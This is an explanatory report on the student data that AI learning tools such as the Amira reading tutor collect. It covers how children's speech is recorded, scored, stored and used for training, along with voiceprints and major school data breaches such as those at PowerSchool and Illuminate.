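# Student data collected by AI learning tools: what teachers worry about, what the risks are and how schools respond

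## AI learning tools in schools and the people who handle student data

AI learning tools are programs that use artificial intelligence to teach, test or correct school students, or to help teachers do so. Most run on a company's servers, so students who use them send information out of the school, such as a recording of a page read aloud, an unfinished essay or a wrong answer in long division. This information is student data whenever someone can connect it to a particular student.

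Schools have passed grades and attendance records to software companies for decades. AI tools also collect recorded speech and students' writing. They often involve more companies, because the firm that sells a tool (the vendor) may rent the AI inside it from another firm. Most of the research on the subject comes from the United States, where public schools belong to districts, local bodies that each run a group of schools and usually sign the contracts for their software. Who keeps the records, and what else they may do with them, depends a good deal on which tool a class uses and who chose it.

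### The tools

Reading tutors that use a microphone serve the youngest children. One of the most widely adopted is Amira, made by Amira Learning. A child of five or six reads aloud from a screen, and the program uses speech recognition to compare the sounds with the words on the page and give immediate feedback. Schwartz explains in *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (2025) that the child has a spoken exchange with the program, whereas older software played a question and offered multiple-choice answers. Speech recognition can also score reading tests. Curriculum Associates, a large publisher, has been adding it to i-Ready, its instruction and assessment product, for exercises such as naming letters and reading nonsense words.

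i-Ready is also an example of an adaptive practice program, meaning one that picks the next exercise according to how the student did on the last. Such programs build up a long list of right and wrong answers, often over several school years. Chatbot tutors work by conversation instead. In Khanmigo, which the nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023, a student types a question and the program replies with hints and further questions, and the record is the whole exchange, including anything personal the student happened to mention. Writing tools such as Grammarly process a student's draft and suggest corrections, so they need the full text.

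Lesson recorders can capture everyone in the room, including children who have never used the app. With TeachFX, for instance, the customer is the teacher, who records a class on a phone or laptop and receives an analysis of the talk, such as how much of it came from students. Some classroom tools use a microphone for other purposes. A science teacher in Education Week's *I Don't Get Burnt Out as Much* (2025) uses Merlyn Mind, a voice assistant, to control her computer screen while she walks around the room.

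Teachers also use AI assistants, which can take in student data even if no student uses them. *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool* draws on the activity of about 87,000 US educators, the top 5% of users of one such product, between May 2023 and November 2025. Much of their use was routine, such as rewriting texts and composing emails. Neither task requires a student's name, but an email to a parent will usually include one. Use in special education is more sensitive. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, found that 57% of licensed special education teachers had used AI to help with the formal plans that schools write for students with disabilities. The figure a year earlier was 39%, on a slightly different question.

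In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 68% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork said they use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, 41% said they use reading and writing assistants, and 14% said they use tutors such as Khanmigo. The tools that companies design for schools, and that districts are most likely to have reviewed, therefore account for only part of the student data that AI companies receive.

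Software that monitors what students do on their devices is a separate product that raises related worries.

### Who controls what

Seven parties can have a hand in a single reading exercise, and they have very unequal control over the resulting record.

Students control what they say or type and little else. Parents usually do not choose the tool, and US law lets schools share records with vendors without parents' consent under certain conditions. Parents also depend on the school to tell them what is happening. When Laird and colleagues asked parents which AI topics they most wanted the school to explain, how it would protect students' privacy was among the top three. No more than 21% of parents had received information on any one of those three topics.

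Teachers decide when a class uses a tool and what goes into it. This matters most with open-ended programs, where a teacher can paste in an anonymous paragraph or a whole essay with the student's name on it. The district holds the contract, creates the student accounts and runs the filter that blocks websites on the school network. What the filter blocks can change a lot from one year to the next. In Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare*, Tammy Wincup, chief executive of the school safety software company Securly, said that most schools had blocked chatbots in 2024–25 and that she expected schools to be much less strict the following year.

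State education departments issue guidance, and some buy software for the whole state. Amira had statewide contracts in ten states by late 2025, according to Schwartz. In such states, the state may have chosen the tool and some of the terms for the district.

The vendor decides what its product records and, unless a contract limits it, how long to keep that data. The vendor in turn relies on cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, which rent out storage and computing, and on AI model developers such as OpenAI and Google. Teachers rarely see these firms' names. SoapBox, a maker of speech recognition for children, worked with about 40 education technology companies before Curriculum Associates bought it in 2023, so a school using a product from one of those companies may have relied on SoapBox without knowing it.

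Some vendors now use their choice of supplier as a selling point. Brisk Teaching, which makes a classroom assistant, uses cloud services to keep student data away from the model developers, although OpenAI and Google say they do not train their education models on user data. The company's founder, Arman Jaffer, told Axios that schools had lost trust in the large AI providers and that it was easier to be able to say Google never touched the data.

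### Two ways into the classroom

A district contract is the slower way for a school to get an AI learning tool. Technology staff review the product, the district and the vendor sign terms that may limit what the vendor does with the data, and the district sets up accounts for whole classes.

A teacher can also sign up alone, with an email address and a click on the vendor's standard terms, without the district knowing. Many teachers try free chatbots this way, without approval or formal guidance. The protections for student data can differ greatly even when the product looks the same. ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, does not train on student data, while some consumer versions of ChatGPT have different policies. Melissa Loble of Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning platform, warned in Axios that data may lose the protection of school policy once a teacher or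 student works outside the school's own system.

Wincup described education technology as a bottom-up industry, in which teachers find tools they like and districts adopt them later. By the time a district adopts a tool, the vendor may have held student work for a year or more under terms the district never read.

Teachers who act alone seldom do so against clear instructions. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers from February and March 2026, reported by Malek Ash and Senseman in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, just 18% had formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI tools, 48% had only informal guidance and 34% had none. Even among teachers whose school supplies AI software, only 35% said that the school has a formal policy on how teachers may use it, according to an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 teachers reported in Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers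 say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026).

Some AI tools reach students without a district or teacher choosing them. Laird and colleagues found that 24% of teachers had seen AI appear automatically in a product they were already using, so the district may have reviewed the product before the AI was added. Common Sense Media found that 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had run into a block on the school network or a school device, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device to get around it. About a quarter of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork have therefore done so, and the school has no contract covering what they type there. Students also use school tools for personal conversations. Of students who talk to AI for personal reasons, 31% told the CDT researchers that they do it on a device or program from their school. A district that supplies a chatbot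 for homework may therefore end up with a vendor holding conversations about family or health.

### The terms in a contract

Contracts and privacy policies lean on a few terms that sound plainer than they are.

Student data means any information tied to an identifiable student. When a seven-year-old is recorded reading a story, the student data includes the recording, the words she stumbled on, and the identifier of the tablet she used if it can be traced to her.

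De-identification means removing names and other details so that a record should no longer point to a particular student. A vendor might replace "Daniel, second grade" with a random number. How well this works depends on which details remain. If the record still gives the school, the grade and a home language of Hmong, and the school has only one Hmong speaker in second grade, the record still points to that student.

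Model training means using data to set or adjust the internal parameters of an AI system. Reading tutors need it because children's speech differs from adults' and classrooms are noisy. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Axios that Khan Academy does not use what students and teachers submit to train the foundation models underneath Khanmigo. That assurance does not cover every use of chats, since a company can also use them to improve its own product without changing the underlying model. DiCerbo also argued that training on a diverse set of student data would make models less biased.

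The retention period is how long a record is kept → Khan Academy deletes Khanmigo chats after 365 days.

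## How a student's speech and answers are recorded, scored and stored

A single reading lesson on Amira can produce a sound file, a transcript, a set of scores and an updated estimate of which reading skills the child has mastered. Amira Learning may keep each for a different length of time. It has published documents on how this works, including a manual, privacy policies for several countries and leaflets for families. These do not always agree, so it matters which one a school has read.

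The easiest way through them is to follow one child. Rosa is an imaginary second grader whose district has bought Amira.

### Rosa's account and the microphone

Rosa's school creates her account for her from its roster, the official list of classes and students. According to Amira Learning's *Amira Tutor/Tutora User Manual* (2026), the company receives her name, school login, school, class, grade and language from the roster, and sometimes a parent's email address. Her teacher and the district's administrators can see this record. If her language is set incorrectly at this stage, she can get the wrong reading practice.

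According to the manual, districts can also import students' race, gender, disability, special education status and economic disadvantage, so that administrators can compare groups of students. Yet in its US privacy policy of August 4, 2026, Amira Learning says it will never take "sensitive demographic information including disability status". A parent who wants to know whether the company holds a record of their child's disability would have to ask the district what it uploaded.

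When Rosa logs in, she chooses a story and starts reading once the microphone symbol turns green. The microphone also picks up other sounds in the room. Amira Learning advises teachers to space children out because background voices interfere with the speech recognition, so Rosa's file may contain words from the child at the next desk. In its undated statement *Amira's Privacy Commitement*, the company says that the software never records unless a student is logged in and actively engaged. Under that policy, the software would not listen throughout the school day, but it could still record a classmate talking in the background of a session.

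The audio travels encrypted to servers that Amira Learning rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). On Chromebooks, a small AI model in the browser now tracks which word Rosa has reached, so that the cursor does not lag. The audio still goes to the servers, where larger models assess how well she read.

### From sound to score

A reading tutor already has the text that Rosa is reading aloud, so it checks whether she read each word correctly, whereas an ordinary speech recognition program has to work out what a person said. If the page has "the red hen ran home" and Rosa reads "the red hen run home", Amira's error-detection model should mark "ran" as misread. Another model then uses the type of error, the surrounding text and Rosa's past results to choose a response, such as helping her blend the sounds or giving her the word. The program lets some mistakes pass to avoid interrupting her constantly.

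At the end of the story, Rosa sees her speed and accuracy. The company's servers hold much more, and Amira Learning says that one session yields hundreds of data points. These include the number of words she read correctly per minute, estimates of individual skills down to single sounds, and an overall reading score on a grade scale, where 2.4 means the fourth month of second grade. Amira's assessment product also calculates a dyslexia risk score, with 30 or more counting as at risk. The company stresses that this is not a diagnosis, but the score is still sensitive and can stay on file after the recording is deleted.

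Rosa's teacher can open a list of every story Rosa has read and, where the audio still exists, see the transcript and hear the recording. Administrators can go from a district-wide chart down to one student and export the results as a spreadsheet. Amira Learning's access controls and deletion schedule don't apply to exported files.

In *Security of Student Data*, an undated document on the website of the publisher Pearson Canada, Amira Learning says that teachers can also override any score they disagree with. Teachers need the recording to do this well, so a district that stores no audio loses most of this check on the program's scoring.

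### Why scores can be wrong

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the program's transcript with a correct one, count the words the program replaced, left out or added, and divide by the number of words the person spoke. If Rosa reads 100 words and the program replaces six, misses three and adds one, the rate is 10%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit to how many words a program can add.

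Speech recognition makes far more errors with young children than with adults. Children's pronunciation is less stable, their pace is uneven and their voices are higher, while developers train most models mainly on adult speech. For this reason, *KIRA* (2026), a reading test for children, uses models retrained on children's speech. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a survey, reports widely varying error rates. In one study of preschool classrooms, the best model had a word error rate of 57.8% for children aged three to five. A newer system, which separates adult from child speech and then transcribes it with OpenAI's Whisper model, had rates of 12% for adults and 18% for children on another set of recordings. In recordings from American homes, the rate for children ranged from 21% to 111% and was higher for younger children.

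These children were mostly talking freely, which is harder to transcribe than reading aloud from a known text. A closer comparison is a reading app in Bambara, a language of Mali. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) reports that further training cut the error rate for children under ten from 56% to 29%, still significantly higher than for older children. The under-tens supplied only 93 of the test utterances, so the figure is rough. Teachers liked the app when the developers tried it in schools in Bamako, but every participating reader was ten or older, so the trial left out the children for whom it worked worst.

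Accents and speech disorders cause a different kind of error, because the child may have read the word correctly. Suppose Rosa says "wed" for "red", as many young children do and some children with speech disorders do for years. A program that compares her sounds with the page may mark the word wrong, and after enough repetitions it may list "r" as a sound she has not learned. A child from the American South who pronounces "pen" and "pin" alike runs the same risk. Developers can reduce these errors by training on recordings of children who speak this way, but that requires collecting more of their speech. The error rates above differ by age and don't measure the effect of accents or speech disorders.

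Amira Learning claims much better results than these studies found. It says in the manual that its model agrees with human experts 96% of the time, about as often as two trained teachers agree with each other, and that accuracy exceeds 95% for every demographic group. In the Pearson Canada document, it says it tests its models at least once a year by accent, age, location and English-learner status, and drops screening questions that prove biased by gender or ethnicity. It gives no separate figure for children with speech disorders, and repeats the overall 96% in the manual's answer to a question about speech impediments.

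An agreement rate can also make a program look better at catching mistakes than it is, because children read most words correctly. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) used a test set from Dutch pupils aged 6 to 13, with 11,322 correctly read words and only 615 wrong words or fragments, apart from inaudible ones. A program that marked all of these as correct would agree with the human markers 95% of the time without catching a single mistake. Amira's 96% may come from a different mix of readers or a different way of counting, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A district would learn more from knowing how many real mistakes the program catches and how many correct words it marks as wrong. Missed mistakes can leave a struggling reader without help, and false alarms can put a child who reads well into extra practice.

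### Storage and deletion

Amira Learning stores each recording under a number, separately from the child's name. In its undated privacy statement, the company says the number is "almost impossible to match back to a specific student". But Rosa's teacher can find her recordings from her progress report, so Amira's systems must keep some link between each recording and Rosa's account for as long as the recording exists. Storing names separately protects Rosa if someone steals only the audio, but it does little if they can also get the names.

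Normally, only Rosa's teacher and authorized school staff can access the audio. The company says that its own employees need senior approval and a specific reason. According to the manual, AWS is the only outside firm that receives audio, and audio never goes to an external speech-to-text service. Amira Learning's *Amira Privacy Policy for Canada* (2026) is looser, since it lists "speech recognition and AI analytics services" among possible service providers. It also classes voice recordings as personal information, whereas in its leaflet for parents, *Amira and Your Child's Privacy*, the company emphasizes that it never stores them with the child's identity attached.

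The AWS rule covers audio only. Other companies may handle other kinds of data, such as roster details, under contracts with Amira Learning.

Amira Learning changed how long it keeps recordings within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. Under Amira Learning's *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated July 20, recordings from US schools remained available while the student was actively using Amira. The August 4 policy lets the district decide how long recordings are kept. According to Amira Learning's *Amira Trust Center*, the default is now no retention, which means the company never saves practice audio and deletes assessment audio within 48 hours of scoring unless the district chooses otherwise. Amira Learning's *Privacy & Security* lists five settings for districts. The strictest keeps no audio, and the others delete it after two days, every weekend, once a month or at the end of the school year.

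This is better for families than the older privacy statement, which offered immediate deletion only to districts that asked for it. But the 2026–27 manual still describes storage as something a district can switch off, and Amira Learning does not explain in its Trust Center what happened to recordings made under the earlier policy.

A parent who wants a child's Amira Learning recordings deleted has to ask the school district, which then instructs the company. Amira Learning promises to delete them within ten business days and confirm in writing, though its model contract allows 30 days. When a subscription ends, the company keeps identifiable data for 60 days in case the district renews. The company says in its Trust Center that it never backs up audio, so a deletion is complete when it runs, but the manual refers to encrypted backups that the company purges on a regular schedule.

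Under the model contract, the company does not have to delete de-identified data and may keep using it after the contract ends. If Amira Learning has already made a de-identified copy of data from Rosa's reading, the district's deletion request may not cover that copy.

### Whether the recordings train Amira's models

In the Pearson Canada document, Amira Learning says it trains its error-detection models on a subset of student recordings, chosen to represent different accents, ages, reading levels and English-learner status. The company anonymizes the recordings, and then people listen and mark whether the child got each word right. According to the manual, specialists have labeled more than 10,000 hours of children's reading.

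To choose recordings this way, someone at the company needs to know a child's accent, grade and language status. The people who label the recordings also hear whatever the child said. If Rosa tells the program her brother's name, removing her own name from the file leaves his in the recording.

Amira Learning's assurances about AI rule out less than they may seem to. Its blog post *What Schools and Families Should Know About Amira, Privacy, and Student Data* says that student data does not train "outside consumer AI models", which would still allow the company to train its own models on that data. The company also uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to help write and check the program's replies in advance. In Anthropic's *Amira helps millions of students master reading with the Science of Reading*, Amira's chief AI scientist, Ran Liu, explains that the program picks from these replies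 during a lesson, so no public AI model runs while the child is reading.

The table shows what each statement covers. It includes an older version of Amira Learning's *Trust Center* page and the company's leaflet *What Makes Amira's AI Responsible?*, which is on the Idaho education department's website.

| Document | Statement | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security of Student Data* | Anonymized recordings train Amira's own models | Names in the training data | Children's voices in the training data, and staff listening to them |
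| *Amira's Privacy Commitement* | No student data trains public AI models | Training ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | Training Amira's own models |
| Anthropic | No public AI model runs during student sessions | Sending a child's words to such a model as she reads | Using outside models between sessions |
| *Trust Center* | Only anonymized features derived from data improve the models | Training on the sound files themselves | Training on measurements taken from the sound files |
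| US policy of August 2026 | Recordings do not "directly" train models | Feeding in the sound files as they are | Training on transcripts, labels or measurements |
| *What Makes Amira's AI Responsible?* | No voiceprints "for identification or authentication" | Using a voiceprint to recognize a child | Making one for another purpose |
| *Amira Trust Center* | Amira never produces a voiceprint | Amira making one for any purpose | Someone else making one from a stored recording |

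A company's statement that it does not train "directly" on recordings may rule out very little. Engineers commonly train speech models on numbers calculated from the sound, such as the strength of each frequency from moment to moment, rather than on the sound file. A company that does this can truthfully say it has not trained on the recording itself.

The statements also differ by country. In July 2026 the US policy said the company used recordings to improve its AI models. The Canadian policy of the same month allows this with de-identified recordings. Under Amira Learning's *Amira EU and UK Privacy Policy* (2026), the company uses data from children's recordings to refine the models, but does not train on an education authority's identifiable data without specific written permission. By contrast, a district that signs the model US contract agrees that Amira Learning may use student data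 to train its speech recognition and assessment models. On its most natural reading, the contract requires de-identification only before data leaves the company and its suppliers. The manual promises that all training uses de-identified data, but the contract prevails where the two conflict.

Amira Learning also gives US districts contradictory advice on how to keep it from training on their data. According to its August policy, choosing no audio storage, or only short storage, prevents this training. According to its Trust Center, storage and "model improvement" are separate settings, and turning off one does not turn off the other. Both could be true only if nothing useful for training remains once the audio is gone, but the company's references to derived data suggest that something might. A district that wants neither storage nor model improvement would be wise to refuse both in writing.

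### Recordings and voiceprints

A voice recording is a sound file, whereas a voiceprint is a short list of numbers that describes how a person sounds. A computer can use a voiceprint to tell whether two recordings come from the same speaker.

To check whether a clip of speech comes from a known speaker, a program first uses a model trained on many speakers to turn the clip into a fixed-length list of numbers. Clips from the same person should give similar lists. The model used in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) produces 192 numbers per clip. The program then compares the new list with the known speaker's stored list, which is an average if several clips are available. It uses cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space and measures how closely the two arrows point the same way, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. If the result is above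 a chosen threshold, the program reports a match.

Whoever holds a recording of a student's voice can make a voiceprint from it years later, even if the company that recorded it did not create one and promised not to. Google describes a similar step in a privacy notice for its voice assistant. If a child uses Voice Match and a parent has allowed Google to save audio, Google may temporarily process a model of the child's voice from those recordings to improve its technology.

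Taking Rosa's name off a file does not make her voice anonymous. Some researchers change the voice itself by altering the numbers that represent it and generating new speech from them. This is difficult with children. According to *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization in Single and Multi-Speaker Speech via Domain-Adapted SSL Models* (2026), tools built for adults make children's speech much harder to understand and can distort the features that reveal a child's age. A reading tutor needs those features, so its maker has good reason to keep the original voices. Amira Learning says it separates audio from names but does not mention altering voices.

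Children's voices change quickly as they grow, and *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (2025) reports that this can make speaker recognition less accurate. This gives children some protection from being identified by their voices. A voiceprint made at age seven may work badly at twelve, but it could still link recordings made in the same school year.

### How much speech a year of practice produces

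Amira Learning recommends about 30 minutes of reading a week. Over a 36-week school year that comes to 18 hours, or 64,800 seconds. Speech software commonly stores 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. The total is:

64,800 seconds × 16,000 samples × 2 bytes = about 2.07 billion bytes, or 2 GB

This is for one child who follows the recommendation all year, and many children do not. In a North Dakota study that the manual cites, the top quarter of users reached roughly 960 minutes (16 hours) or more a year. Compressed files would also take up much less space.

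Recognizing a speaker takes far less speech. Most systems work on a single utterance and become more accurate with more speech, according to *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests on disguised voices, analyzing the words as well as the sound cut the error rate by more than 15% with only five utterances. Rosa reads a set text, so her words would do less to identify her than free conversation would.

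If each utterance lasts ten seconds, five take less than a minute, and Rosa records 6,480 in a year. A district that deletes audio every weekend may still hold 30 minutes of her voice by Friday, or 180 utterances. Deleting audio sooner reduces the number of recordings that someone could steal or misuse, but enough speech remains to identify a child unless the tool is set to save no audio.

The files made from a recording also take up far less room than the recording itself. At 60 words a minute, a transcript of the whole year would be about 65,000 words, or roughly 400 kilobytes. A voiceprint of 192 numbers, at four bytes each, takes 768 bytes. Someone could delete the 2 GB of audio and still keep these small files.

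### Chatbots, practice programs and classroom recorders

A typed conversation with a chatbot tutor involves no voice recording, so there are no errors from misheard accents and no recording that someone could use to copy the student's voice. The sensitive data are the personal details the student types, and reading tutors can collect such details too. Amira Learning says its reading tutor, Amira, is not a chatbot, and the program cannot chat about everyday things. But from third-grade reading level upward, some stories end with open questions that students answer aloud or in writing, and the program records whatever they say or write.

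Adaptive practice programs record a student's answers, and often how long each one took. From these they calculate which skills the student has probably mastered. A score can be wrong because the student guessed or slipped, or because the question was badly written. The files are small and easy to copy between systems, and many companies may handle them. The curriculum publisher Amplify's *Student Data* page lists ten outside companies that process its student data, for purposes that include hosting, rostering, database queries and video tutoring. Even without voice recordings, these records can together show in detail what a child found difficult.

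Classroom recorders may never score an individual student, but they often record a whole lesson from a distance. The software has to work out who is talking before it can analyze the lesson. Telling adults from children does not identify anyone, but telling one child from another commonly uses the same kind of numerical voice description as a voiceprint, although the program may discard it after analyzing the lesson. The high error rates from preschool classrooms apply most closely to these tools, so a teacher should trust a summary of her own talk more than a transcript of what a quiet five-year-old said at the back of the room.

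## How student records can be exposed or misused

The breaches that affected the most students involved ordinary school software, such as enrollment databases and systems for handing in homework. AI learning tools add new kinds of student data to the same chain of software suppliers. Some of the harms people expect from these tools have happened elsewhere, and others are still guesses.

The table ranks six routes to harm, with the strongest evidence first. "Documented" means it has happened to real people, "demonstrated" means researchers have done it in an experiment, and "feared" means it is plausible but has no well-known case.

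| Route to harm | Evidence in general | Evidence for AI learning tools in schools |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or accidental exposure of records | Documented, for tens of millions of students | Feared for school tools; documented for a language app and AI toys |
| Reuse for advertising or product development | Documented | Partly documented, since some vendors' own terms allow training |
| Teachers pasting student details into general chatbots | Leaks of chatbot conversations documented | Harm to a particular student feared |
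| Wrong scores and lasting profiles | Wrong predictions documented | Scoring errors demonstrated; lasting harm feared |
| Re-identification, or extraction of data from a trained model | Demonstrated, mainly with adults' data | Feared |
| Disclosure to immigration authorities | Documented for health records | Feared |

### Illuminate Education

Illuminate Education is a Wisconsin company that stores student records for schools and districts. In late December 2021 a hacker entered its cloud databases with the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The databases held the personal data of 10.1 million students, including mailing addresses, dates of birth, school records and health information.

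The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, filed a complaint against Illuminate in December 2025, alleging that another firm had warned the company about security holes as early as January 2020 and that it had not properly fixed them. Illuminate also stored student data in plain text until at least January 2022, although it had promised in contracts with schools to encrypt it. Encryption might not have stopped someone with a working login, but closing the old account would have. Some districts, with more than 380,000 students in total, waited nearly two years to hear about the theft.

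The FTC finalized its order against Illuminate in June 2026. The company must run a proper security program, publish a schedule showing why it collects each kind of data and when it will delete it, and stop misrepresenting its security or how quickly it reports breaches. The first draft required the company to delete data it no longer needed. The final version also forbids it to collect or keep data it does not reasonably need for its service. That change followed pressure from a privacy group, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026). Each violation of the order can cost the company up to $51,744.

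The order became final four and a half years after the theft, by which time a child who had been in second grade when it happened was finishing sixth grade.

### PowerSchool

PowerSchool sells student information systems, the databases where schools keep enrollment details, contacts and grades. In December 2024, hackers took data on 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers from about 6,500 of the company's 18,000 customers, according to The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers*. The breach was about six times the size of Illuminate's.

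The hacker used a stolen login with high-level privileges. It belonged to a subcontractor who did technical support from outside the United States, according to *IPC Rules* by the Canadian law firm Lerners. Many Canadian schools had left on a setting that gave PowerSchool's support staff permanent remote access to their databases, so one login opened all of those databases. A PowerSchool executive admitted that the account did not use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), according to NBC New York's *US children data hack could impact millions of students*. The security firm CrowdStrike later found earlier intrusions in August and September 2024, according to Teiss' *PowerSchool data breach investigation reveals earlier security breach*.

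PowerSchool noticed the theft on December 28, after receiving a ransom demand for about $2.85 million in Bitcoin, and told schools ten days later. The hackers threatened to publish data including Social Security numbers, medical information and home addresses. PowerSchool paid in return for a promise to erase the data. The hackers kept it anyway and began extorting individual districts in the US and Canada, SecurityWeek reports.

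Matthew Lane, a 20-year-old former student at a Massachusetts university, was sentenced in October 2025 to four years in prison and ordered to repay about $14 million. *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) does not name his victims, but PowerSchool confirmed to Global News that Lane was behind its breach. Lane had returned roughly $160,000, and most of the ransom was still missing.

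Privacy regulators in Canada, where the PowerSchool breach affected more than 5.2 million people, partly blamed the schools. According to OIPC Alberta's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025), some or all of the school bodies had signed contracts without necessary privacy and security terms, could not check PowerSchool's safeguards, and had not limited support staff's remote access to the time needed for repairs. The commissioners also asked provincial governments to help schools bargain with vendors, which suggests they did not expect a school board to get better terms on its own.

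The legal cases are ongoing. Texas has sued PowerSchool, alleging that it misled schools about its security. In March 2026 a federal judge in California allowed students, parents and teachers to pursue claims including negligence, according to *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, by their lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow.

### Canvas and other breaches in 2026

A 2026 breach of Canvas, the Instructure system that many schools and universities use to set assignments and exchange messages, may have been larger still. In early May, a group called ShinyHunters replaced the Canvas login page with a ransom demand and threatened to leak data from 275 million people at nearly 9,000 institutions, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. That would be almost four times as many people as in the PowerSchool breach. The figure comes from the hackers, and Instructure gave no total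 in its public account of May 8, according to On EdTech's *Instructure Is Risking the Trust That Built Canvas*.

Instructure confirmed that the hackers took names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages between users. It found no evidence that they took passwords, dates of birth or financial details. The messages are harder to assess than the other data because their contents vary. A message to a teacher may be trivial, or it may explain why a student has missed two weeks of school.

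The hackers got in through a weakness connected with Free-For-Teacher accounts, which teachers can open for free without going through their school. In Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), the US Education Department advised institutions to remove or disable such accounts if nobody manages them. When teachers sign up alone, the risk usually falls on their own students, but here the free accounts gave hackers a way into a system that other schools had paid for and reviewed.

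Instructure then announced that the hackers had agreed to delete the data, but did not say whether it had paid them (Education Week, 2026). After the PowerSchool breach, schools have little reason to rely on such a promise. The Instructure breach affected about 160 British universities, but the known damage there was limited, according to *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (Scroxton, 2026).

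In October 2026 hackers stole personal data from ETS, which manages testing services for California's public schools. *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reports that the data covered millions of current and former students who had taken the state's required tests. Students cannot easily avoid such a vendor, and it can keep their records after they leave school.

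Smaller companies can hold more sensitive records. In March a hacker claimed to have taken tips from P3 Global Intel, a service that lets students confidentially report threats or worries about classmates. *A Potential Breach of an Anonymous Tip App* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) reports that the suspected breach could have exposed students from more than 30,000 schools. The hacker said they wanted to show that the tips were neither secure nor anonymous.

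### Whether AI tools or voice recordings were involved

The Illuminate, PowerSchool and Canvas breaches did not involve an AI tutor, and the companies and authorities have not listed voice recordings among the kinds of data exposed. It is not established whether the ETS theft included any recordings. The hackers mostly used old-fashioned methods, such as logging in through a forgotten account or with a stolen password, and the same methods would work against a company that stores recordings of children's voices.

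The closest case to a reading tutor is Abceed, a popular English-learning app from Japan whose users record themselves practicing. Security researchers at Cybernews found more than 46 million of its files, nearly 10 terabytes, in online storage that anyone with the right address could open. TechRadar's *English learning app used by Sony and Paramount* reports that most were private audio recordings and that the app has about five million users. According to Compare the Cloud, the company secured the storage after the researchers told it about the problem. The exposure does not prove that criminals accessed the files, and many of the users were presumably adults.

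The 10 terabytes average about 2 megabytes for each of the five million users, or roughly a minute of audio at the usual uncompressed rate for speech. A minute is enough to help a program recognize a speaker.

AI toys for young children have had similar accidents. Bondu left more than 50,000 of children's chat logs on a website that anyone with a Gmail account could access, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Staff working for US senators found that anyone could download thousands of audio replies from another toy, Miko, and that many contained children's names. Miko's chief executive denied any breach and said that the company does not store children's voices, as reported in 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026). Even if the company stores only the toy's side of a conversation,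 a reply such as "That sounds scary, Maya" reveals something about the child.

### Schools that use more AI report more breaches

In the 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 28% of teachers who used AI for many school purposes said their school had suffered a large-scale data breach in the previous school year, compared with 23% of those who used it for some purposes and 18% of those who used it for few or none. Laird and colleagues present breaches as one of several risks that rise with AI use.

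The difference is probably not due to chance. With 226 teachers in the top group and 259 in the bottom one, a simple calculation gives a range of about 2 to 18 points for the true gap. But the survey cannot show that AI caused any of the breaches, and there are good reasons to doubt that it caused many.

The study covered the 2024–25 school year, when PowerSchool told thousands of schools about its breach, a theft that had nothing to do with teachers' use of AI. Teachers who use a lot of technology may also be more likely to hear about a breach or remember it, and they may work in larger districts with more software of every kind. The researchers counted each teacher's own uses of AI, which is a poor measure of how much the whole school uses. They also did not establish whether the AI use or the breach came first.

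AI tools could plausibly add to the risk of a data breach, since each extra tool means another company holding student data. A test of this would need to compare districts of similar size with similar software, before and after they adopted AI tools, using official breach notices rather than teachers' memories.

### Reuse by companies

Reuse is harder to notice than theft because the company already has the data and may believe it has permission. The clearest case involving children's voices comes from outside schools. In 2023 the FTC and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and ignoring some parents' requests to delete them. The FTC said the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children. Amazon denied breaking the law and paid $25 million to settle.

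Makers of reading tutors have the same incentive, and Amira Learning already trains its own models on some students' recordings. Schools may reasonably agree to this, but it becomes misuse when the company goes beyond the agreement or when the terms are so confusing that nobody at the school understands them.

School apps are known to send data to advertising and analytics companies. *Australian children's data at risk through approved school apps* (Mackey-Laws, 2026) reports on a University of New South Wales study of about 200 Android apps that Australian schools use or education departments recommend. The researchers found that 89.3% of the apps sent data to other companies before the user had done anything except open the app. Almost 68% contained at least one tracking or analytics tool, and only about one in four behaved as its privacy policy said it would. Among apps presented as made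 for children, 76% departed from their policies in some way, compared with 67% of general educational apps.

This was mostly information about the device and how people use it, which is much less sensitive than a recording of a child struggling to read. But most of the apps sent a persistent identifier, which can link a child's activity across several apps. Almost 80% also had passwords or access keys written into their code, where an outsider could find them.

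The London university LSE and the children's charity 5Rights Foundation audited five AI tools used in education, including Grammarly and MagicSchool. They reported that one AI personalization app exposed children's data to commercial tracking from adult websites despite its privacy claims.

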